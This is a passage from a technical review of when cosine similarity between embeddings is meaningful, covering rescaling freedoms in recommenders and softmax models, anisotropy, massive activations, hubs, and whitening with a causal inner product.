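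However, a general-purpose Qwen3 model trained for search on 82,000 examples scored 54.4 with cosine and 14.9 with the plain dot product. Using the length of document vectors at search time helped only models that had been trained with it, and made results worse for the others.

Scaling embeddings to length one does not always remove the information that was in their lengths. *PACE* (2026) trained embeddings with either cosine or the dot product, scaled them all to length one and plotted them. After dot-product training, the vectors that had been long were in a different region from those that had been short, so a vector's original length could largely be inferred from its direction. After cosine training, the two groups were mixed together.

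### Arbitrary cosines in linear models

Even where length is irrelevant, what the model learned may not determine the angles between embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for linear recommender systems, which have closed-form solutions.

The data form a matrix X with one row per user and one column per item, which records who watched or bought what. The model looks for two matrices A and B, each with one row per item and k columns, such that XABᵀ comes close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings. Training also penalises large values, to stop the model from memorising the data, and there are two common ways to do so:

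1. Minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + ρ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. Minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + ρ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product, the predictions and the penalty unchanged. But it stretches some coordinates of the item embeddings and shrinks others, which changes the cosines between items.

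The exact solution shows how far this can go. The singular value decomposition of X finds patterns of items that the same users tend to choose, and orders them by strength σ₁, σ₂ and so on. With these patterns as the columns of a matrix V, the best product is

ABᵀ = V S Vᵀ, where S is diagonal with entries s_i = 1 / (1 + ρ/σ_i²)

The factor s_i is close to 1 for a strong pattern and close to 0 for a weak one. The objective determines S but not how to divide it between A and B. An even split gives A = B = V√S. If we then choose D = √S, all of S moves to the users' side and B is V. When k equals the number of items, V is a square matrix whose rows are all at right angles, so every pair of different items has cosine zero, although the recommendations do not change. The opposite choice, D = 1/√S, moves all of S into the item embeddings.

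For example, suppose there are two items and two patterns. One pattern is "both items", with s₁ = 0.9, and the other is "one but not the other", with s₂ = 0.1. A user who has chosen only the first item then gets a score of 0.5 for that item and 0.4 for the second in all three rows of the table.

| Share of S in the item embeddings | First item | Second item | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
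| half (√S) | (0.67, 0.22) | (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
| all | (0.64, 0.07) | (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, which fixes how each pattern's scale is divided between them. Each pattern whose strength σ_i exceeds ρ enters the item embeddings with weight √(σ_i − ρ), and weaker ones drop out. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. Earlier experiments had found that the first objective predicts unseen data better.

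To see what happens when k is smaller than the number of items, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. Each item belonged to one of five clusters and had its own popularity, and each user had random preferences among the clusters. They trained 50-dimensional embeddings with both objectives. A good similarity measure should have recovered the five clusters. Under the first objective, three reasonable choices of D gave very different similarities between items, and the second objective gave yet another set. They compared the results by eye and did not score how well each matched the clusters. The simulation illustrates the algebra more than it independently tests it.

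Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity, or comparing the rows of XABᵀ, where D cancels. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers have different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models. Language models have the same kind of freedom at the softmax, where D is the special case of a diagonal A. Training may still favour one version, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, resembles the second objective more than the first.

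### Cosines between unembeddings

Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) uses this to prove that for any two unembeddings in a softmax model, there are models with the same probabilities for every input in which their cosine is 1 and others in which it is −1.

The unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every unembedding in the model changes these two to (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), whose cosine is 1.

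Geometrically, the shift moves the origin and leaves the points where they are. Two points have a cosine of −1 if the origin lies on the line segment between them, and 1 if it lies on the same line but beyond one of them. The theorem deals with one chosen pair, and a shift that gives that pair a cosine of 1 will generally give other pairs different cosines. In models that use a single table for both token embeddings and unembeddings, the shift would also change the model's input unless the two tables are first separated.

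Centring the unembeddings removes this freedom. One could go further and require every unembedding to have length one. Nielsen shows that neither repair makes cosine a reliable guide to probabilities. Consider four tokens with these unembeddings:

- a = (0.1, 0.995)
- b = (0.1, −0.995)
- c = (−0.1, 0.995)
- d = (−0.1, −0.995)

The four token vectors average to zero and have length one (up to rounding). Tokens a and b have a cosine of −0.98, while a and c have a cosine of 0.98. If the context embedding is (50, 0), the logits are 5, 5, −5 and −5, so a and b each get a probability of almost exactly one half and c gets about 0.00002. The two likely tokens therefore have nearly opposite vectors. The context embedding is long and points along the first coordinate, so the small difference between a and c in that coordinate produces a large difference in their logits, and their agreement in the second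 coordinate has no effect.

A softmax model's ranking of two tokens depends on the difference between their unembeddings, by the log-odds formula. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosines between all differences of unembeddings determine which rankings of the tokens the model can produce. The cosines between the unembeddings themselves do not determine this. For example, suppose two tokens have unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a third has unembedding (1, 1), it ranks first for the context embedding (1, 1). If the third instead has (0.5, 0.5), the cosines between the unembeddings are unchanged, but its logit is always the average of the other two, so it can never rank first alone.

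Even the differences determine only which rankings are possible; which of them occur depends on the context embeddings that the model computes from real text. Whether cosines are informative also depends on the classifier. A sigmoid classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, based only on the sign of the dot product λ·γ_y. Nielsen and Grivas show that in this case the cosines between the label vectors do determine which combinations of labels are possible. Word2vec's training objective is of this type, so a cosine that is informative about word2vec vectors may not be informative about a language model's unembeddings.

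The theorem's argument for a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 doesn't apply to context embeddings, because shifting them changes the probabilities. If we treat context embeddings as arbitrary functions of the text, multiplying them by A⁻ᵀ can still change the angle between two of them to anything strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. A final RMSNorm restricts this further.

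### Training on the unit sphere

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra of Steck and colleagues but blames the training objective. Their model learned from dot products, so training gave its angles no meaning. On this view, every embedding should stay at length one during training, and so remain on the unit sphere. Rescaling by D would then move some embeddings off the sphere, so the freedom to rescale would not arise. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't solve the problem, because cosine similarity already divides by length and the cosines in the table above still differ.

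The published proof has a gap. Suppose a rescaling multiplies the squared i-th coordinate of every item by t_i, and every item b keeps length one. Then

Σ_i (t_i − 1) b_i² = 0

for every item. Bouhsine concludes that an item must be zero in every coordinate where t_i differs from 1. But some of the terms can be positive and others negative, and they can cancel. The items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) are at right angles. Multiplying their squared coordinates by 1.5 and 0.5 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length one but have a cosine of 0.5.

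The conclusion holds if the items' vectors of squared coordinates span all k dimensions. Each item gives one linear equation in the numbers t_i − 1, with its squared coordinates as coefficients, so under this condition the only solution is t_i = 1 for every i. In the example, adding the item (1, 0) is enough, because the rescaling would stretch it from length 1 to 1.22. The condition is easy to meet with many varied items.

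However, D is diagonal, and an objective that depends only on the product ABᵀ allows any invertible matrix in its place. Bouhsine's version of the recommender problem fixes the item embeddings at length one but doesn't constrain the user embeddings. If k equals the number of items, any linearly independent unit vectors can then serve as item embeddings, because A can compensate. The solution B = V therefore satisfies Bouhsine's constraint, even though the cosine between any two different items is zero.

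With fewer dimensions, a change of coordinates C has to preserve the length of every item. This puts one linear condition per item on the symmetric matrix CCᵀ, which has k(k + 1)/2 independent entries for k dimensions. A problem the size of Steck and colleagues' simulation would have 1,000 conditions on 1,275 entries, leaving at least 275 independent ways to change the cosines. The conditions limit C to rotations and reflections only if the items are numerous and varied enough to fix all the entries. For embeddings with 768 dimensions, that takes at least 295,296 items.

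Contrastively trained text embedders are in a much better position. These models, such as BGE, E5 and many in the sentence-transformers library, learn from pairs of texts that belong together, for instance a question and a passage that answers it. For each question q, training raises the probability of the right passage p:

P(p | q) = exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ_p' exp(cos(q, p')/τ)

where the sum runs over the right passage and some wrong ones, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities respond. Large training sets contain far more than 295,296 texts. More directly, the cosine between two texts is the quantity that training adjusts, whereas the recommender's objective never compared two items with each other. For these models Bouhsine's defence is convincing, even though the proof needs repair.

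Parupudi's comparison supports cosine as a reasonable choice for encoders trained with a cosine objective, though not always the best one. Nine of the ten such encoders belonged to the group in which the best of the 18 other measures improved on cosine by only 0.001 on average. Other measures did better on the tenth, E5-Mistral, whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions despite its training.

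Cosine similarity also supplies only one notion of similarity. Two photographs may show the same breed of dog against different backgrounds, and a single cosine combines breed and background into one score. Kannan, Park and Veitch (2026), in *Anchor Divergence for Semantic Geometry in Contrastive Learning*, let the user choose which property to compare. The user writes a set of short texts about that property, called anchors, and the model turns each image into a probability distribution over them. Two images count as similar if their distributions are close in KL divergence. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a contrastively trained model of images and text to search for images that showed the same finding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the search results rose over cosine by 0.047 for fluid around the lungs, by 0.013 on average over 13 findings, and hardly at all for fractures.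 The gains are small, but they came entirely from the change of measure, because the image vectors were the same throughout. The model's training had compared images only with texts, so cosine between two images was also less justified here than cosine between two texts is in a text embedder.

The defence does not extend to models trained to predict the next token, such as GPT-2, Llama or the base versions of Qwen. Their training does not constrain the length of the unembeddings, so Nielsen's theorem applies in full. A final RMSNorm largely fixes the angles between context embeddings, but the loss never compares two context embeddings, so their cosine may not measure similarity of meaning even when it is well defined. Researchers who use it to measure similarity of meaning need to check it against something else, such as human judgements or the model's own predictions.

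## Dominant directions and their effect on similarity scores

In many language models, the vectors of two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity above 0.9. This happens because the vectors are spread unevenly, a property called anisotropy. They can share a large offset from zero, or they can vary much more along a few directions than along the others. A model can have both forms of anisotropy, and each needs a different correction.

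### Offsets and high-variance directions

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, so their cosine is 0. If we add the offset (0, 0, 3) to each, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is now 9 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. More generally, if two vectors of length one have cosine c and we add an offset of length s at right angles to both, the cosine becomes

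(c + s²) / (1 + s²)

With s = 3, two opposite vectors have a cosine of 0.8, and two vectors with an original cosine of 0 now score 0.9. In this simple case, the offset doesn't change the order of the pairs by similarity. Subtracting the offset from the vectors restores the original cosines, as does subtracting 0.9 from every score and dividing by 0.1. If the original vectors differ in length, the offset changes the direction of short vectors more than that of long ones, which can change the order.

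A high-variance direction distorts similarity scores more. Suppose the third coordinate is 3 for half of the texts and −3 for the other half. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) have the same first two coordinates but a cosine of −0.8, while (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, 3) have opposite first coordinates but a cosine of 0.8. The third coordinate largely determines which pairs count as similar. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because the mean of that coordinate is already zero.

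Researchers usually check for anisotropy by averaging the cosine over random pairs. In the second example that average is close to zero, so the check would miss the problem. IsoScore instead measures how evenly the variance is spread over all directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting all the vectors by the same amount leaves IsoScore unchanged, so it misses a shared offset that the average cosine can detect.

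### From word vectors to transformers

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both forms in every set of word vectors they tested. The average vector was about a sixth to a half as long as a typical word vector, and after they subtracted it, a few directions still held much of the variance. To remove both, they subtracted the mean, used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions of greatest variance, and deleted each vector's component along the top few, roughly one direction for every 100 dimensions.

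Mu and Viswanath compared cosines with human similarity ratings on seven datasets, using word2vec and GloVe vectors. Deleting the dominant directions raised the correlation in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points out of 100. The largest gain was for GloVe on rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0. Scores on analogy questions hardly changed. They expected this, because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels part of what their method removes. The deleted directions did carry information, since a word's position along the top two depended strongly on how common the word was.

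In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied models whose word vectors depend on the sentence (ELMo, a recurrent network, and the transformers BERT and GPT-2). In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A baseline this high can reverse the interpretation of a score. If the occurrences of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, they seem nearly identical, but if random words average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's baseline from that layer's scores.

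Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) attributed that cone to a few coordinates. Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so they could measure each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, 3 of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, a single coordinate supplied at least 99%. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In word2vec, the coordinate that contributed most supplied only 3%.

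An offset could explain these shares without changing which pairs rank as most similar. To test whether the top coordinates affect the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted them and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed without the top coordinate explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate deleted and 23% with three deleted.

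They also set each coordinate to zero inside the model and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine had very little effect on the predictions.

Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, was the most effective correction. It brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had very high variance. After standardisation, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The loss of information about word meaning that earlier work reported in late layers was therefore at least partly an artefact of the similarity measure.

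### Massive activations

Some extreme values occur only at particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B. In a middle layer, up to four of about 40,000 values were extreme, the largest around 2,600 compared with a median of 0.2. The extreme values were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the second layer, stayed nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few layers.

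Setting these four values to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. So the model depends on these values, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text. From the third layer on, most attention goes to the tokens that have them.

Values this large dominate cosine similarity. On average the two biggest are 2,557 and −1,507, which alone give a vector a length of about 2,970. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, they contribute a length of only 32. Two such vectors then have a cosine above 0.99 whatever their other coordinates are. Many researchers make a sentence embedding by averaging the token vectors, which carries the problem into the embedding. In a sentence of 20 tokens with one affected token, averaging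 reduces the contribution of the two large values to a length of about 150, still several times 32. Leaving the affected tokens out of the average avoids this.

Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with large values at most tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier dimensions in the same model, and none of them was coordinate 1415 or 2533. Correcting for one kind may therefore leave the other in place.

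Massive activations remain common. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer. When that coordinate is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the layer outputs massive values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3 can exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can store, which causes errors when people run or fine-tune the model.

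### Measurements on newer models

Representations are less uneven at a model's input than in its later layers. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in 13 models from the BERT, GPT-2 and T5 families, all several years old. The average cosine ranged from 0.02 for RoBERTa-base to 0.53 for DistilBERT, with GPT-2 at 0.27.

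Cosines measured inside newer models are much higher. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines between unrelated questions of 0.979 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.938 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this leaves a gap of only about 0.02 between "unrelated" and "identical", so the paper rescales its scores by that gap. Models trained on computer code also have high baselines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that, even in the least affected layers, random pairs had cosines of 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder, so it subtracts the mean before making any comparisons.

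Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured how unevenly models' representations of multilingual text are distributed. Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and the older OPT-6.7B all had an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs. But in the layer where a model's languages overlapped most, 2 principal components held 98% of the variance in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, while in OPT it took 3,477. OPT's high cosine therefore seems to come mainly from an offset, which subtracting the mean would remove. In the other two models, a couple of directions would still dominate after centring.

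High-variance directions also affect scores that compare sets of vectors. Holmström and colleagues tested which measures of overlap between languages predicted how well a model fine-tuned on English would do the same tasks in other languages. Linear CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions, showed no relation to performance in the other languages across 21 models. A score based on nearest neighbours in the full space had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that performance.

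### Cosine against eighteen alternatives

If a few directions distort cosine similarity, another measure might do better. Parupudi compared 19 measures on 19 encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence implies the other. The scores below are rank correlations with those labels.

The result depended on the share of total variance in the coordinate with the most variance. In the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, cosine scored 0.602 on average and the alternatives hardly improved on it. In the other nine, cosine scored 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. The table shows five of the encoders. The first four are general language models, and the last is an embedder trained with a cosine objective.

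| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate | Gain of the best alternative over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.907 | 10% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.004 |

The gain had a stronger linear correlation with the share of variance (0.95) than with the average cosine (0.69). E5-large, for example, has an average random-pair cosine of 0.70, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's, but only 0.2% of its variance is in the largest coordinate, and it belongs to the group in which cosine did well. This fits the arithmetic above, where a shared offset raised all the scores but did not change their order.

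On the nine uneven encoders, rank correlation between the two vectors did best, scoring 0.053 higher than cosine. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so a value of 500 counts only as the highest of 768. Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each coordinate by the size of the values, scored 0.051 higher than cosine. Manhattan distance, which unlike Euclidean distance does not square the differences, scored 0.028 higher. If two vectors differ by 10 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of 100 others, the large coordinate makes up half of the squared Euclidean distance but only 9% of the Manhattan distance. The dot product did worst, scoring 0.152 lower than cosine.

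Parupudi then deleted the top ten principal directions from each encoder's vectors. On the uneven encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternative measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Deleting ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. Deleting the top directions therefore helped more than replacing cosine with another measure, which would have raised the average to about 0.38. Neither change brought the uneven encoders up to the level of the evenly spread ones.

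Another reason to prefer repairing the vectors is that rank correlation, Canberra distance and Manhattan distance all depend on the coordinate axes. An RMSNorm model's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. The rotation preserves every cosine but changes these three measures. For example, rotating the space by 45 degrees reduces the Manhattan distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 2 to 1.41. A rotation that spread GPT-2's largest coordinate over all 768 coordinates would probably remove much of these measures' advantage. Standardisation also depends on the axes, but deleting principal directions gives equivalent results however the space is rotated.

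### Cosine closeness and task performance

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested the common assumption that vectors close together carry the same information. They used four models from the BERT family, which place a special token at the start of every text to represent the whole text. For each sentence, they took the vector of that special token, the average of the ordinary token vectors, and the vector of one random token. They computed cosines between the three, then trained linear probes on each kind of vector for 216 language tasks.

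How close the special token's vector was to the average vector didn't predict whether probes would perform similarly on the two. In Electra, the vectors were almost orthogonal, yet on a task about whether a pronoun agrees in number with its noun, probes scored 0.94 on the special token's vector and 0.98 on the average vector. In RoBERTa, the vectors were close, but the scores were 0.35 and 0.83.

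Nastase and Merlo also trained a small network to recognise sentence structure from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. It still worked for BERT and Electra, so even nearly orthogonal vectors held the information in a similar form. This is possible because such a network can rely on a few directions in which the vectors agree, while cosine adds up contributions from every direction. A different constant offset for the special token could also make the cosine small without affecting the information the vectors contain about a sentence.

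The experiment is good evidence that we can't infer from cosine similarity alone whether two representations contain the same information. But it compares different vectors for one sentence, so it doesn't show that cosine similarity fails to rank different sentences by meaning. It also doesn't test embedding models trained for similarity.

### Frequent words

Anisotropy makes unrelated vectors look similar, but cosine can also understate the similarity between two uses of a common word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". People had judged whether the word had the same meaning in both. The researchers classified the meanings as the same when the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word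 was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but the cosine was above the threshold in only 25%. More frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers controlled for the number of senses each word has.

Their explanation is that the vectors of a common word are more spread out. They collected ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. Its radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If the centre of a ball is at distance R from the origin and its radius is r, the largest angle between two vectors inside it is 2 arcsin(r/R). Suppose R = 10 for two words. If r = 2 for the first, that angle is 23 degrees and every pair has a cosine of at least 0.92. If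 r = 4 for the second, the angle is 47 degrees and the cosine can fall to 0.68. A threshold of 0.8 would then accept every pair for the first word but could reject some for the second, even if neither word's meaning changed.

This two-dimensional sketch of a mechanism does not fully account for the data. Correcting for the effect is also hard. Adding word frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

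### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs can arise because distances become nearly equal. If we draw points from a standard normal distribution in 3 dimensions, some pairs are very close together, but in 300 dimensions most distances are around 25 and practically none are below 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points to which it has no real connection.

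Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They listed ten neighbours for each item and called something a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of the lists.

First they used the model's own comparison, between a context embedding and the unembeddings, and took the ten most probable next tokens as each context's neighbours. In each dataset, every model had at least one token that was a neighbour of more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. These hubs were tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time on one dataset, compared with 28% for other tokens. They also proved that the equal-distance effect can cause these hubs only if the model's predictions approach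 equal probabilities for all tokens.

Then they compared unembeddings with each other by Euclidean distance. Hubs appeared again, but they were mostly junk. Pythia's were long runs of spaces, and OLMo's were word fragments such as "remn" and "glimp". How often these tokens appeared in the neighbour lists was unrelated to their frequency in text. Comparing context embeddings with each other also produced hubs, which were neighbours of texts with unrelated meanings. Scaling the vectors to length one, which gives the same neighbours as cosine, removed the high hubness only for OLMo's unembeddings. People often interpret a vector by listing its nearest neighbours, so it helps to check whether the same tokens appear in every list.

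### What removing directions can discard

Some researchers object to treating uneven spread as a defect, because it can be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words by default. These coordinates combine with the unembeddings to raise the logits of common tokens, and the other coordinates together can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Holmström and colleagues cite work in which making the spread of the vectors less even during fine-tuning improved performance, and work showing that perfectly even spread is incompatible with clusters. For example, if texts about law and texts about cooking form two separate groups, the vectors have to vary more along the line between the groups.

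This is a strong argument against removing the directions from the model itself, as is the collapse of Llama 2 without its massive activations. It is a weaker argument against correcting a copy of the vectors before comparing them, because the model still uses the originals. Subtracting the same mean from every text's vector leaves the differences between texts unchanged. Whitening, which gives every direction equal variance, and deleting the top directions are riskier because they shrink or erase the largest differences.

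A direction that mostly reflects word frequency may be worth removing when comparing the meanings of words, but not when testing whether two contexts lead to similar predictions, because frequency is part of what the model predicts. In Parupudi's ten evenly spread encoders, deleting the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions held some information about meaning.

The number of directions to delete is also a choice, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results depended heavily on it. For RoBERTa's last layer, deleting one direction worked better than deleting seven, and for GPT-2's last layer no number gave a significant improvement.

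## Inner products built from covariance

One can whiten the vectors, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, instead of deleting a chosen number of dominant directions. Whitening changes angles in the same way as replacing the dot product with a different inner product. For a model's unembeddings, there is an argument that this inner product reflects how concepts relate to each other, though some of the evidence for this claim turned out to be weak.

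### Whitening step by step

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings, including "roi" and "reine", the French for "king" and "queen".

| Token | Unembedding | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| reine | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The mean μ is zero. Each coordinate has variance 5, and the covariance of the two coordinates, which here is their average product, is 4. The covariance matrix Σ therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its inverse Σ⁻¹ has rows (5/9, −4/9) and (−4/9, 5/9).

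The tokens have a variance of 9 along the line from "king" to "reine" and 1 along the line from "queen" to "roi". Whitening subtracts the mean and then divides the component along each line by its standard deviation, here 3 and 1. In symbols, x becomes Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). This turns the rhombus formed by the tokens into a square.

The step from "king" to "queen" is (4, 2) and the step from "king" to "roi" is (2, 4), so their cosine is 0.8. After whitening, the steps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are orthogonal. We can get the same result without moving any points, by measuring the original steps with

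⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

The corresponding distance, the Mahalanobis distance, is measured in standard deviations. The ordinary distance from the mean is 4.24 for "reine" and 1.41 for "queen", but the Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 1.41 for both.

Standardisation, which worked well in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, ignores correlations. It would not help here because both coordinates already have the same variance.

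If a reparameterisation multiplies every unembedding by an invertible matrix A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in xᵀΣ⁻¹y. Adding a constant vector to all unembeddings doesn't change Σ. Angles between steps under this inner product therefore stay the same under every reparameterisation that preserves the softmax output, while ordinary cosines can change. The covariance still depends on which tokens one includes and how much weight each gets, so invariance doesn't determine a unique inner product. Whitening also magnifies directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise.

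### Concepts and causal separability

Park and colleagues derive the same formula from a requirement about concepts. They define a concept as a feature of the output, such as its language, that one can change without changing anything else. They write a two-valued concept with an arrow, as in male⇒female, and specify it with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen").

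Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, so that every combination of their values makes sense. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

Each concept W has two directions, if it is linearly represented at all:

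- The probe direction γ̄_W is the direction that the differences between unembeddings share across all of W's counterfactual pairs.
- The steering direction λ̄_W is a displacement of the context embedding that makes the concept more likely and leaves the odds for every separable concept Z unchanged.

By the log-odds formula, these definitions require λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0. In the example, (2, −1) meets both conditions for male⇒female. Adding it to a context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6 and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" against "king". Adding the probe direction (2, 1) instead raises the two log-odds by 10 and 8, so the output becomes more French as well as more female.

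A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are orthogonal:

γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0

Under this requirement, Mγ̄_W has a dot product of zero with every separable γ̄_Z. Its dot product with γ̄_W is positive because M is positive definite. These are the conditions for a steering direction. Only one direction meets these conditions if the probe directions of W and d − 1 concepts separable from it span the space. So M converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction. Researchers can then build steering vectors from pairs of words, which are much easier to find than pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept.

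### Why the inverse covariance

Finding M directly would require thousands of concept directions, so Park and colleagues also assume that for separable concepts, the readings λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with every token counted equally. For example, if we draw a word at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption might fail in ordinary text if, say, French texts were disproportionately about men.

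The derivation takes three steps:

1. Suppose d concepts are all separable from one another and their probe directions span the space. Scale each direction to length one under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then means GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. Because the steering directions are the columns of MG, uncorrelated readings mean that GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
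3. Together these give Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Σ⁻¹.

In the four-token example, the columns of G are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and GGᵀ is exactly Σ.

Park and colleagues have no principle that determines D in the third step. They set it to the identity because M then depends only on Σ. Other values of D stretch the whitened square into a rectangle along its sides, which keeps the concepts orthogonal but changes the angles between other directions, such as the diagonals. The derivation also assumes that a causal inner product exists and that a model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 mutually separable concepts, although nobody has listed such a set.

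The matching inner product for context embeddings is λᵀΣλ′, which uses Σ instead of its inverse. Under this inner product, the squared distance between two context embeddings is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between their logits. This variance weights every token equally in every context. Weighting tokens by their probabilities in each context would make the inner product change from one context embedding to another.

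### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 counterfactual word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded words like "princess" that Llama 2 splits in two.

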